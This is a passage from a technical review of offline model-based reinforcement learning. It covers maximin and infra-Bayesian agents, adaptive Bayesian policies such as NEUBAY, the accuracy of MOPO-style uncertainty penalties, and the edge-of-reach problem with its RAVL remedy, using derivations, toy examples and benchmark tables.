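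$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C^\dagger\log(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

leaving out a constant inside the logarithm. Here $n$ is the number of transitions, and $C^\dagger$ measures how well the data cover $\pi^*$. More precisely, it is the largest ratio, over models in the class, of a model's mean squared error where $\pi^*$ goes to its mean squared error on the data.

The data need to cover only one good policy, and the rule does not require an error estimate for each state and action. But the true model must belong to $\mathcal{M}$, which is the realizability assumption that infra-Bayesianism is meant to avoid. The theorem also concerns only how much data the rule needs, not how to compute the best worst case when $\mathcal{M}$ is large.

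### Learning with incomplete hypotheses

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis limits what the environment can do without describing it fully. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) study an agent that makes a sequence of decisions, using models that assign a credal set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations to each action $a$. In every round, the environment can choose any distribution in that set, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. One of their examples is a household robot. Ordinary probabilities describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but not the people around it, whose reactions to it may be hard to predict.

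Appel and Kosoy also distinguish their models from those in most work on robust reinforcement learning, which assumes that each set is a ball around a known center and that the training data come from the center. $\mathcal{U}$ is such a ball, centered on the learned model. In their framework, the sets can have other shapes, and the agent has to learn which set applies.

Its performance measure compares the agent with the best worst case that $M$ allows. Let $f^M(a)$ be the lowest expected reward of action $a$ over the distributions in $M(a)$. After $N$ rounds, the regret is

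$$\max_{\theta}\left(N\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\sum_{t=1}^N r_t\right]\right),$$

where $\theta$ ranges over all environments that obey $M$. The true environment can obey several models at once. An agent with low regret for all of them earns an average reward close to or above the best guarantee that any of them offers.

The framework also covers multi-step problems if each "action" is a policy for a whole episode. For $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of length $H$ and $N$ episodes, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of about $H\sqrt{S^3AN}$, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was about $H^2(SAN^2)^{1/3}$. With 100 times as many episodes, the new bound on the regret per episode falls by a factor of 10 and the old one by a factor of about 4.6. However, their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

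These results do not transfer directly to a fixed dataset, because the agent reduces its regret through further interaction. The guarantee also applies only if the real environment obeys at least one model in the class. This requirement is weaker than realizability, but an environment can still violate it.

An agent with low regret can also behave foolishly, as a critical review showed in 2023 with a simple example. An agent sees a 0 or a 1 at every step. A 1 gives it a loss of 10, and a 0 gives it no loss. Action Y adds 1 more to the loss than action X, and neither affects what the agent sees. One policy takes Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and takes X forever once the pattern breaks. Each hypothesis sets a range for the probability of a 1 at every step.

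If the upper limit is well below 1, the pattern soon breaks by chance and the policy loses little. If the limit is 1, an adversary could keep the pattern going, but the agent would then lose only 6 per step on average, compared with 10 under a constant stream of 1s. The worst case is therefore the constant stream, which the policy handles well. The policy has low regret under every hypothesis, yet it takes the worse action forever in a real environment that alternates.

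A worst-case guarantee provides little assurance about how well the agent does in histories that go better than the worst case. One remedy is to add the hypothesis that every other observation is a 0. The alternating pattern is then the worst case, and the policy's regret is 1 at every step. The agent therefore needs hypotheses that account for most of the ways it may get lucky, and nobody knows how detailed they would have to be. The review described the general guarantees proved so far as fairly weak, but better than what classical learning theory provides when the true environment is outside the hypotheses.

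### Traps and the pessimistic agent with a mentor

Regret bounds are also a poor fit for irreversible mistakes, which this literature calls traps. Suppose that in one possible world, going left on the first step leads to maximum reward forever and going right leads to none, and that in another the reverse is true. No policy can have low regret in both, and Knightian uncertainty doesn't help. Learning results therefore need assumptions that limit how long a mistake's effects last, for example that the agent can always get back to any state, or that every episode starts afresh.

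In a 2020 discussion with Kosoy, Michael Cohen pointed out the similarity between infra-Bayesianism and his own pessimistic agent. After reading some of his paper, Kosoy replied that the two were very different. Cohen's agent used pessimism to avoid traps but assumed realizability, whereas infra-Bayesianism dealt with unrealizable environments and was, roughly speaking, unrelated to the problem of traps. Cohen agreed that his proofs assumed realizability, but said that only some of them concerned traps and that the two agents choose actions in a similar way. Kosoy accepted that both use maximin and that it might be possible to combine the two approaches.

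Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized Bayesian agent. At each step, it selects world-models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set, so a larger $\beta$ makes it more pessimistic.

Because such an agent tends to avoid anything new, it can defer to a mentor, who may be a human. To decide when to defer, it samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its current beliefs and estimates the reward the mentor would get. It defers if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

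Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. Their safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any event in a chosen complexity class, there is a setting of $\beta$ at which, with probability as close to 1 as the designers like, the agent never causes the event for the first time, though the mentor might. The designers don't need to specify the event. The result requires the true environment to be among the models, and the agent is not computable in practice.

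Cohen and Hutter's agent does not carry forward the value of ruled-out branches. In the coin example, with equal probabilities on the two environments and $\beta$ of at least 0.5, both answers would have a worst case of 0 once the coin showed heads, so the agent would ask its mentor, which a network deployed without supervision cannot do.

### Extracting a maximin policy

None of these works studies policy extraction, so the following argument is a derivation from their definitions, not a published result.

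Suppose the agent on the known road knows that braking at the slippery stretch X is worth 4 and accelerating there is worth $-20$. It is uncertain only about whether the road can lead to X. The table gives each policy's worst-case return for three sets of models. Y is another unseen stretch, where every action is worth $-20$.

| Models in the set | Brake at X | Accelerate at X | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
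| No slip; 5% slip to X | 5.9 | 4.7 | Brake |
| No slip | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| No slip; 5% slip to X; 5% slip to Y | 4.7 | 4.7 | Tie |

With the first set, the agent plans to brake, because it reaches X under at least one model and its choice there affects the worst case. With the second set, it doesn't reach X under any model, so both policies have the same value and maximin allows either. This resembles the ties in tabular pessimistic value iteration, except that here the agent knows which action is better but has no reason to take it.

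The third set shows that adding models can also remove a reason for caution. With that set, the worst case for the policy that brakes is the slip to Y, and the agent then loses 4.7 whatever it does at X. $\mathcal{U}$ has the same weakness, because it contains a model that gives Y a 5% probability.

An infra-Bayesian agent that reaches X would not necessarily break these ties. With the third set, reaching X rules out the slip to Y, but the update keeps that model as an offset of 4.7, so the worst case remains 4.7 for both actions. With the second set, the only model gave X a probability of zero, so its scale falls to zero, its offset is 6, and both actions tie again. In both cases, the final step of the update fails because it divides by the amount that the lower expectation can still vary, which is zero. If the agent's prior gives even a small probability to a separate hypothesis that contains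 only the slip to X, the average over hypotheses favors braking.

A planner that starts again from X and forgets the other branches compares 4 with $-20$ and brakes in all three cases. Forgetting restores a reason to be careful at X, whereas in the coin example it removed the reason to follow the better plan. Dynamic consistency keeps the agent to its original plan, but that plan may not have covered X.

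If the maximin policy is unique, updating and replanning give the same actions as following the original policy, so an extracted network that copies this policy exactly doesn't need the set of models. Where the original policy has a tie, infra-Bayesian replanning may not resolve it either, though a planner that starts afresh could. The network also has to take the history as input, since an infra-Bayesian policy can depend on more than the current state.

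A real network learns from a limited set of states. Suppose the designers use the first set of models but generate training states only with the learned model, which predicts no slip. The planner's policy includes braking at X, but the training data leaves that out. If the network accelerates at X, its worst-case return falls from 5.9 to 4.7. The guarantee still holds at the lower value, as it did for MOPO, and the designers can find that value by running the trained network in every model in the set.

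The designers could avoid the loss by generating training states with all the models. If half the simulated trips use the model with the slip, about one trip in 40 reaches X, and the network gets a target there. This works only if the set includes that model. Uehara and Sun's rule with $\xi=0.0001$ keeps a model that differs from $\hat P$ only by a 5% slip on the road if the road makes up at most 4% of the data. Otherwise, the rule excludes the model, and the network gets no targets at X even when the designers simulate every model in the set.

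## The case for adapting to uncertainty instead of penalizing it

A deployed agent can observe the results of its actions, which its designers did not have, and use them for the rest of the episode. Penalizing uncertainty discourages the actions the agent would learn most from. Some researchers therefore argue against extracting a fixed cautious policy. They think the network should instead infer during deployment which of the plausible environments it is in.

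*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) developed this idea for offline reinforcement learning. In one of its examples, most of the logged trips through a city use big roads and a few use a shorter side street. A pessimistic policy stays on the big roads, while a policy without pessimism takes the side street and may get stuck there. A better policy would start down the side street and turn back if something unexpected came up.

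### Averaging over plausible environments

Let $P(M)$ be a prior probability for each possible environment $M$. The dataset $D$ turns it into a posterior $P(M\mid D)$, which gives more weight to environments that explain the data well. Two environments that differ only outside the support explain the data equally well, so the data can't favor either. The Bayesian objective is the average return over the posterior:

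$$J_{\text{Bayes}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right].$$

The maximin rule would use the worst of these environments in place of the average.

Maximizing this average is equivalent to playing a game with hidden information. At the start of each episode, chance draws an environment from the posterior, and the agent isn't told which. Ghosh and colleagues call this game an epistemic POMDP (a partially observable Markov decision process in which the hidden part is the identity of the environment). Every transition is evidence about the draw. After a history $h$, the weight on $M$ is proportional to

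$$P(M\mid D)\,P(h\mid M),$$

and Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy needs only the current state and these weights. In a known environment the state alone would be enough. Here the weights change as the episode goes on, so the agent may act differently on two visits to the same state.

They also show how much worse a policy can do without memory. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor, $n$ steps from either end. Each step costs 1, and the exit is at one end, but the data don't show which. An agent with memory can walk to one end and, if there is no exit, walk back to the other. This takes $n$ steps half the time and $3n$ otherwise, for an average of $2n$. A policy that depends only on the agent's current position must act randomly to be able to reach both ends, and it then needs at least about $n^2/2$ steps on average. With $n=100$, that is 5,000 steps compared with 200.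 No choice of penalty fixes this if the penalized policy still depends only on position.

### A bandit with one unseen arm

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, compared penalizing uncertainty with adapting to it on a two-armed slot machine. The known arm pays 1 with probability 0.5, and all 1,000 logged pulls are of that arm. They trained an ensemble of reward models, which disagreed about ten times as much on the unseen arm as on the known one. With a large enough penalty weight $\lambda$, the agent always pulls the known arm, whatever the other arm pays.

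The Bayesian agent had no penalty but could remember its own pulls, and it trained on reward models sampled from the ensemble. It learned to try the unseen arm briefly and then stick with the better arm. Over 100 pulls, it earned slightly less than the penalized agent when the unseen arm was worse and clearly more when the unseen arm was better.

One simple rule is to pull the unseen arm ten times and keep it only if it gives a reward at least six times. The table shows expected totals over 100 pulls.

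| Chance that the unseen arm pays | Known arm only | Ten trials, then choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 46 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 47 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 67 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 90 |
| Unknown, uniform between 0 and 1 | 50 | 60 |

If the unseen arm never gives a reward, the rule earns 45, so a maximin agent would stay with the known arm. In the last row, every policy without memory averages 50, even one that always pulls the unseen arm, so the whole gain of 10 comes from remembering the results. Recomputing a penalty at every step wouldn't produce this gain, because an agent that never pulls the unseen arm collects no data that could shrink the penalty.

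### NEUBAY

Ni and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm for simulated robots, NEUBAY (from "neutral Bayesian").

1. Train 128 dynamics models on the dataset and keep the 100 that predict held-out data best. This ensemble stands in for the posterior, with equal weight on each model.
2. Pick one model, and pick the first part of a logged episode as the starting history.
3. Continue the episode in that model. The policy chooses each action from the whole history so far.
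4. Stop when the episode ends, or when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest value it takes anywhere in the dataset.
5. Train a policy and a critic, both with memory, on the real and simulated steps, without a penalty. Then repeat from step 2.

NEUBAY keeps the same model throughout a rollout, because a policy can't learn to recognize which model it is in if the model changes at every step. When disagreement between models is high, NEUBAY ends the rollout and uses the critic's estimate of the return that would have followed. This resembles MOReL's HALT state, except that the policy isn't penalized merely for entering an uncertain region.

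### Why long rollouts reduce overestimation

Without a penalty, the critic's tendency to overrate unfamiliar actions becomes a serious problem. After a rollout of $H$ steps, the training target for the first step is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j r_j+\gamma^H\,Q(h_H,a_H).$$

The last term is the critic's estimate at the end of the rollout. The rollout may end at an edge-of-reach state, where training uses the critic's estimate but never corrects it. With $\gamma=0.99$, this term has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256. If the critic overestimates the final history's value by 100, the target is too high by 95 in the 5-step rollout and by 8 in the 256-step rollout.

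Ni and colleagues give a bound for the general case. If the final estimate is wrong by $\epsilon$ and training leaves an error of at most $\delta$ at each step, the error at the first step is at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,\delta+\gamma^H\epsilon.$$

Lengthening rollouts from 5 steps to 256 raises the multiplier on $\delta$ from about 5 to 92, so long rollouts help only if the errors from training are small compared with the error at the end. The bound also measures error against the policy's true value *in the sampled model*, so it doesn't cover mistakes in the model itself, which accumulate over a long rollout.

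NEUBAY limits prediction errors with the cutoff in step 4 and with layer normalization, which here restricts how far the predicted state can move in one step. Without layer normalization, these errors exploded in 16 of 18 tests.

The experiments support the argument about rollout length. On one dataset from a hopping robot, where 0 is random and 100 is expert, NEUBAY scored 111 with its usual cutoff, 95 with rollouts fixed at 256 steps and 4 with rollouts fixed at 10. A stricter cutoff, at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data, shortened rollouts to roughly 1 to 10 steps. Scores then fell to 5 or below on 16 of 28 datasets, and the critic's values were far above the policies' actual returns.

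### How much of the benefit comes from adapting

NEUBAY set new best average scores on seven of 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin, but its overall averages were below those of the best conservative methods. On walking and running data, it averaged 80 to their 84 in the D4RL collection and 65 to their 73 in NeoRL. It averaged 21 to their 35 on tasks with a robotic hand, and 29 to their 65 for an ant robot in a maze. Like their competitors, Ni and colleagues tuned settings for each dataset in the true environment, which an offline user can't do.

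NEUBAY's performance varied with the type of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies and on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with fairly broad coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. The result on datasets from poor policies fits the bandit, where the data were also poor.

Removing the policy's memory or adding a penalty shows more directly what each contributes. The table leaves out five datasets on which NEUBAY scored about zero.

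| Benchmark | NEUBAY | No memory | Penalty, $\lambda=0.2$ | Penalty, $\lambda=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 75.8 | 80.4 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking and running (9) | 64.7 | 66.8 | 59.8 | 42.5 |
| Robotic hand (3) | 42.2 | 36.4 | 34.2 | 34.1 |
| Ant in a maze (4) | 43.2 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 12.0 |

On most of the walking and running tasks, a policy without memory did about as well. Ni and colleagues suggest that a single observation may often be enough there to tell the models apart. Those scores are therefore good evidence that long rollouts can replace a penalty, but weak evidence that adapting during deployment helps. Memory was essential in the maze, though the best conservative method averaged 68 on the same four datasets. Penalties also helped a great deal in some cases. With $\lambda=0.2$, the score on one hopper dataset rose from 54 to 106.

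Ghosh and colleagues had found a similar pattern with their algorithm, APE-V. They describe the gain from adapting as relatively minor on D4RL, because those datasets rarely leave several distinct hypotheses open. The gain was larger when they built uncertainty into the task. In one test, the agent must use a picture it has never seen to work out which of four doors is unlocked. The adaptive agent often got out even when only one of its five value networks identified the right door, because it could try another door after a failure. The pessimistic agent sometimes tried no door at all, because at least one network assigned a low value to each promising direction, which left staying put with the highest penalized score.

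### Adaptive priors and irreversible actions

In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that offline training should produce an "adaptive policy prior", a policy that remembers what has happened, still tries uncertain actions and corrects itself when they fail. Their claim is limited to policies that will keep learning after deployment, which users increasingly allow through memory, planning or further training. Heavy pessimism makes this adaptation harder, because an agent that almost never takes an action may never discover that the action is good. They acknowledge that existing benchmarks rarely measure improvement during deployment, and propose scoring agents over several consecutive episodes.

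One objection to adapting is that some actions can't be undone. A driver can back out of a side street, and trying a locked door only wastes time. But if an action crashes the car, the agent can't use what it learned.

In their position paper, Ni and colleagues say that a Bayesian agent explores only when the expected benefit of the information exceeds the action's expected loss. In the bandit example, suppose that the first pull of the unseen arm also has a probability $q$ of losing 1,000. Under the uniform prior, the ten-trial rule gains about 10, so it is worth using only if $q$ is below about 1%. Averaging over the posterior accounts for irreversible harm only if the posterior gives that harm a realistic probability. An ensemble trained on data without any crashes has little basis for predicting one. The trap experiment described earlier showed how much harm a badly wrong prior can do.

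Both papers also allow for some pessimism, and the NEUBAY paper suggests restoring the penalty where safety is critical. This helps, but a penalty based on disagreement doesn't distinguish between an arm that might yield a high reward and one that might cause a disaster, so a $\lambda$ large enough to rule out the second may rule out the first too.

Adapting can itself produce caution when a cheap test is available. At the slippery stretch X, suppose half the models value accelerating at 20 and half at $-4$, while all of them value braking at 5. Accelerating averages 8, so an agent that must choose at once accelerates and gets the true value of $-20$. Now let the agent first touch the brakes, at a cost of 1, to find out how slippery the road is. The plan to test and then choose is worth

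$$\tfrac12\times20+\tfrac12\times5-1=11.5,$$

so it tests. The road turns out to be slippery, as the second half of the models predicted, and the agent brakes and gets $4-1=3$.

### What extraction has to preserve

Extracting an adaptive policy into a network without memory can remove its entire advantage. The bandit has only one state, so a memoryless network can only learn a fixed probability of pulling each arm. Under the uniform prior, the ten-trial rule pulls the unseen arm 51% of the time on average. A network that copies this frequency pulls both arms about equally often regardless of their rewards, which lowers the expected total reward from 60 to 50.

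NEUBAY's policy has memory but runs without the ensemble, so the policy network has to encode both how to interpret evidence and how to act on it. APE-V keeps an ensemble of critics at run time and gives its policy the current weight on each critic as an input. The agent lowers a critic's weight when that critic's values don't fit the rewards and states that follow. During training, APE-V pairs each logged state with randomly drawn weights, which trains the policy to act on many different beliefs, but only in states from the data.

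Neither design covers a history that no sampled model could produce. If every model gives the slip to X a probability of zero, Bayes' rule cannot assign weights to the models. The network still chooses an action, but it was never trained on that history. NEUBAY's theory avoids this case by assuming that the true environment is among the posterior's models. The position paper acknowledges that memory alone may not be enough when the real environment differs substantially from what the data specify, and it suggests planning at run time.

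NEUBAY's cutoff also removes some of the histories from which the policy would learn to adapt. In the bandit experiment, simulated episodes ran for all 100 pulls with no cutoff. The cutoff from the robot experiments would end every rollout right after the first pull of the unseen arm, because disagreement about that arm is high. The policy would then never be trained to make a choice after seeing the unseen arm's reward.

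## Whether the penalty corrects the error it was designed for

MOPO's guarantee assumes that the penalty $u$ is admissible and that training finds a policy with a high return over whole episodes in the penalized model. Experiments can check both assumptions. In practice, $u$ is a heuristic, and MOPO trains on rollouts of at most five steps.

### The assumed penalty and the computed one

Computing the distance $d$ that an admissible penalty has to bound would require the true dynamics. MOPO's substitute, the largest spread that any network in its ensemble predicts, is

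$$u(s,a)=\max_i\ \|\Sigma_i(s,a)\|_F,$$

where $\Sigma_i$ is the $i$-th network's spread and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This spread is meant to represent noise in the environment. But the usual simulated walking and running tasks have no noise, as Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out. All of the model's error there comes from limited data and imperfect fit. The predicted spread may be large where the fit is poor, but nothing guarantees this outside the data.

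Noiseless environments also make $d$ uninformative. The true next state is a single point, and a Gaussian prediction gives any single point zero probability, however small its variance. The total variation distance is therefore 1 and $d$ is 2 at every state and action, so the smallest admissible penalty is the same everywhere and can't steer the policy toward regions where the model is accurate. Empirical studies avoid this problem by comparing $u$ with the squared distance between the predicted and true next states, which is closer to the version of the theorem for smooth value functions.

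Newer theory still makes a similar assumption. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* proves in one step that penalized values are pessimistic, because it assumes that the weighted penalty is at least as large as the model's error in the backed-up value wherever the method relies on its model.

### Ranking errors and measuring them

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compared several penalties with the model's true error. One test applied models to data from policies other than the one that produced their training data. A harder test measured the errors that an optimizer exploits. For this test, Lu and colleagues trained policies in the model without a penalty, selected some whose returns the model greatly overestimated, and replayed each step of their model-generated trajectories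 in the real simulator. The table gives each penalty's rank correlation with the true error, where 1 means that the penalty puts the errors in exactly the right order.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other data | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, other data | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement between two networks (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
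| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The penalties ranked errors fairly well, but less well on HalfCheetah once a policy had exploited the model. They were worse at measuring the size of the errors, with linear correlations between 0.41 and 0.64.

These penalties also tracked the model's error better than they tracked distance from the data. A step with an error in the top 10% had a higher penalty than another step about 90% of the time. For the steps farthest from the data, the figure was below 80%. The theorem requires the penalty to track error, and a model can be accurate far from its data, so a low penalty doesn't show that a state is close to the data.

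*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, November 2026) gives clearer evidence that a penalty can rank errors well while underestimating their size. It examines the penalty from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which trains a policy for a four-legged robot in a learned simulator and penalizes disagreement among five predictors. Over 100-step predictions, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error. If disagreement also matched the size of the errors, about 68% of them would be within one standard deviation. At the first step only 16% were, and the spread would have to be 6.6 times as large to reach 68%. At 100 steps, the share was 4.6%.

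The result at 100 steps is weaker evidence against the penalty than it appears, because it compares accumulated error with a one-step spread, and MOPO's theorem needs $u$ to cover only the error of each single step. A larger $\lambda$ could also make up for a constant factor of 6.6. But an admissible penalty has to cover the largest errors as well as typical ones, and Singh found that large errors were more common than a normal distribution would predict. After the spread was rescaled so that the expected share of errors fell within one standard deviation, only 84% of errors at 100 steps fell within two, compared with the expected 95%. The data came from one robot walking on flat ground, and Singh trained no policy, so the effect on performance is unknown.

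Part of the shortfall comes from the ensemble's design. The five predictors share 89% of their parameters, so an error in the shared part shifts all five predictions together and produces no disagreement. Five fully separate networks did better, but their spread was still too small, because an error that all five make doesn't show up as disagreement.

An ensemble may not be necessary. Benechehab and colleagues replaced MOPO's ensemble with a single model that predicts the components of the next state one at a time, each conditional on the ones before. The model's predicted spread was well calibrated, and the resulting policies did better on standard benchmarks than those from ensembles.

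Disagreement can also fail to track error in models that learn from camera images. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, measured disagreement among five such models of a running robot. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when a policy trained for the task chose the actions and 0.03 when the actions were random. Adding a measure of distance from the training data improved the ranking slightly for these models, but the same formula made it slightly worse for two other types of model, where disagreement alone had correlations of 0.78 and 0.42.

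Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, studied image-based models that simulate the future in a compressed internal state. When rollouts began in unfamiliar states, the simulated states tended to drift toward familiar ones. Disagreement then fell even as the simulation diverged from reality, and the model overestimated returns if the familiar states had high rewards. A model that directly predicted the robot's physical state became unstable in the same situation, and its disagreement stayed high.

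MOPO's bound can still hold when disagreement is low late in a rollout. The telescoping lemma attributes the error in estimated return to the transitions the model predicts incorrectly, so the penalty must be large on the incorrect steps that lead back to familiar states. If the penalty is too small there, later steps don't compensate for it.

### States whose values nobody trains

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that short rollouts cause the main problem on these benchmarks, and that this problem is different from the error the penalty was designed to correct. If they are right, the penalty's accuracy matters less.

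In this example, an agent moves along a line of positions numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step, it can stay where it is or move one position to the right. The dataset contains only position 0. There are no rewards, so every true value is 0. The model is perfect, and rollouts last three steps. One rollout goes as follows.

1. The agent moves from 0 to 1. Training updates the critic's value at 0, using its value at 1.
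2. The agent moves from 1 to 2. Training updates the value at 1, using the value at 2.
3. The agent moves from 2 to 3, and the rollout ends. Training updates the value at 2, using the value at 3.

No update directly changes the value at position 3, because the agent can't get there before the third step, when the rollout ends. A rollout can also end at position 2 if the agent waits once, but other rollouts continue from that position, so training can correct its value.

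Suppose the critic wrongly values position 3 at 10. With $\gamma=0.99$, the values at 2, 1 and 0 become 9.9, 9.8 and 9.7, and the policy learns to move right, toward a reward that doesn't exist. The error can also grow, because the critic is a single network, and an update at 2 changes its output at 3. If the value at 3 stays 5% above the value at 2, each update multiplies the value at 2 by $0.99\times1.05\approx1.04$. After 100 updates it is almost 50 times as large.

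Sims and colleagues call position 3 an edge-of-reach state. Let $\rho_{t,\pi}(s)$ be the probability that a rollout under policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$, starting from a state in the dataset. With deterministic dynamics and rollouts of $k$ steps, $s$ is edge-of-reach if

$$\rho_{k,\pi}(s)>0\ \text{ for some }\pi,\qquad \rho_{t,\pi}(s)=0\ \text{ for all }\pi\text{ and all }t<k.$$

When the dynamics are random, the probability is very small instead of zero. More simulation doesn't help, because no policy can reach such a state early enough to try an action there.

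Sims and colleagues isolated the effect in a toy environment, a plane on which each action moves the agent. Training used the true dynamics, with rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. Returns rose at first. After about 25 rounds, the policy began directing the agent toward places where the critic had no data, and by about round 160 the agent was reaching edge-of-reach states. The critic's values then grew without limit, and the final policy moved the agent to an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the rewards. When Sims and colleagues inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned successfully.

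### Replacing the learned model with the true one

The main experiment applies the same idea to the standard benchmarks. If model errors were the only problem, a perfect model should give the best results. Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true simulator and kept the short rollouts. This leaves no model uncertainty to measure, so ensemble penalties become zero and all methods that rely on them reduce to the same algorithm. The table compares this algorithm with MOBILE, a leading method that penalizes actions for which the ensemble's networks imply different values, and with RAVL, the remedy Sims and colleagues propose. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "mixed" data from its training history, and "medium-expert" data from that policy and an expert.

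| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | Same method, true model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
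| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

The perfect model ruined performance on five of the nine datasets and made almost no difference on two. The experiment shows that the penalty had been preventing a failure unrelated to model error. Someone who really had a perfect model could avoid that failure by simulating whole episodes, so the experiment doesn't predict their results.

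MOPO's lower bound still holds in this experiment. With the true model, $u=0$ is admissible, so every policy has the same return in the penalized model as in the real environment. The search for a good policy fails. On Hopper medium-expert, training ends about 100 points below a policy that RAVL finds, and the guarantee weakens by the full shortfall. Running the trained policy in the model for full episodes would reveal its low return.

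The same mechanism may explain MOPO's score of 24 on Hopper medium-expert data, where plain imitation scored 112. Lu and colleagues raised a MOPO-like method's score on this dataset from 25 to 106 by using 43-step rollouts, a penalty weight of 39 and more networks. MOPO had been tuned using only the values 1 and 5 for both rollout length and penalty weight. Because Lu and colleagues changed several settings together, it is unclear how much of the gain came from longer rollouts.

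Sims and colleagues also examined the usual explanation with the learned model. Without a penalty, the critic's values grew beyond $10^{10}$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a constant reward $r$ is worth $100r$, so the model would have had to predict rewards of about $10^8$ per step to justify such values. Its rewards on Walker2d medium-expert averaged 3.96, the same as the true rewards. Inflated rewards therefore can't explain the growth, though a model could still mislead the policy in ways that don't inflate values that much.

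Sims and colleagues suggest that a penalty on model uncertainty can help with untrained values because both model uncertainty and untrained values tend to occur far from the data. They compared MOPO's penalty with the disagreement among several critics, which is high where values are untrained, and found linear correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets. These correlations are modest, so the penalty is at best a rough substitute for a direct check on the critic.

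### Taking the lowest of several critics

RAVL (short for "reach-aware value learning") drops the penalty on model uncertainty and trains $N$ critics, usually 10. Each one learns from the lowest of their estimates at the next state:

$$Q^n(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ r+\gamma\min_{i=1,\dots,N}Q^i\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

Where rollouts have supplied enough data, the critics give similar estimates, so taking the minimum changes little. At an edge-of-reach state, each critic extrapolates differently, so the minimum is likely to be low. For example, if the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the lowest of ten estimates is too low by about 15 on average, compared with about 6 for the lowest of two, the usual number in soft actor-critic.

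This works only if the critics make different errors. If all ten also share an error of $+20$, the minimum is still too high by about 5. RAVL therefore includes a training term that encourages the critics to differ. The size of their disagreement may also need adjusting. *UNIQ* (2026) describes a model-free method that subtracts a multiple of the critics' standard deviation, and it calibrates the standard deviation because its scale varies from task to task.

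RAVL takes the minimum value across an ensemble of critics, a technique from the model-free method EDAC. EDAC's critics train only on logged actions, so their estimates differ for actions unlike those in the data. RAVL's critics also train on the policy's own actions in simulation, so their estimates differ mostly for states that appear only at the end of rollouts. This leaves the policy freer to depart from the logged behavior. On HalfCheetah mixed, RAVL scored 75 and EDAC 61.

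RAVL's success with the true model is strong evidence that untrained values caused the collapse. With learned models, it roughly matched the best penalized methods, which shows that a model penalty was unnecessary on these benchmarks. Sims and colleagues attribute this partly to the high accuracy of the learned models on these benchmarks. They describe model error as a separate problem that may need its own penalty elsewhere. In their tests with camera images, they kept such a penalty alongside the critic ensemble because it improved performance.

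Later work supports the mechanism but suggests that model penalties also do something else. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) also describes accumulating errors in value estimates as a drawback of short rollouts, and the overestimation that Ni and colleagues found with short rollouts fits the same account. However, a penalty roughly doubled the score of their long-rollout method, NEUBAY, on both the Hopper dataset mentioned earlier and one collected from random behavior (from 24.5 to 48.2 on the latter). NEUBAY's long rollouts already limit the effect of untrained values, so the penalty was probably correcting something else, perhaps model error, though this isn't certain because some of the rollouts still end early.

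### The effect on the extracted policy

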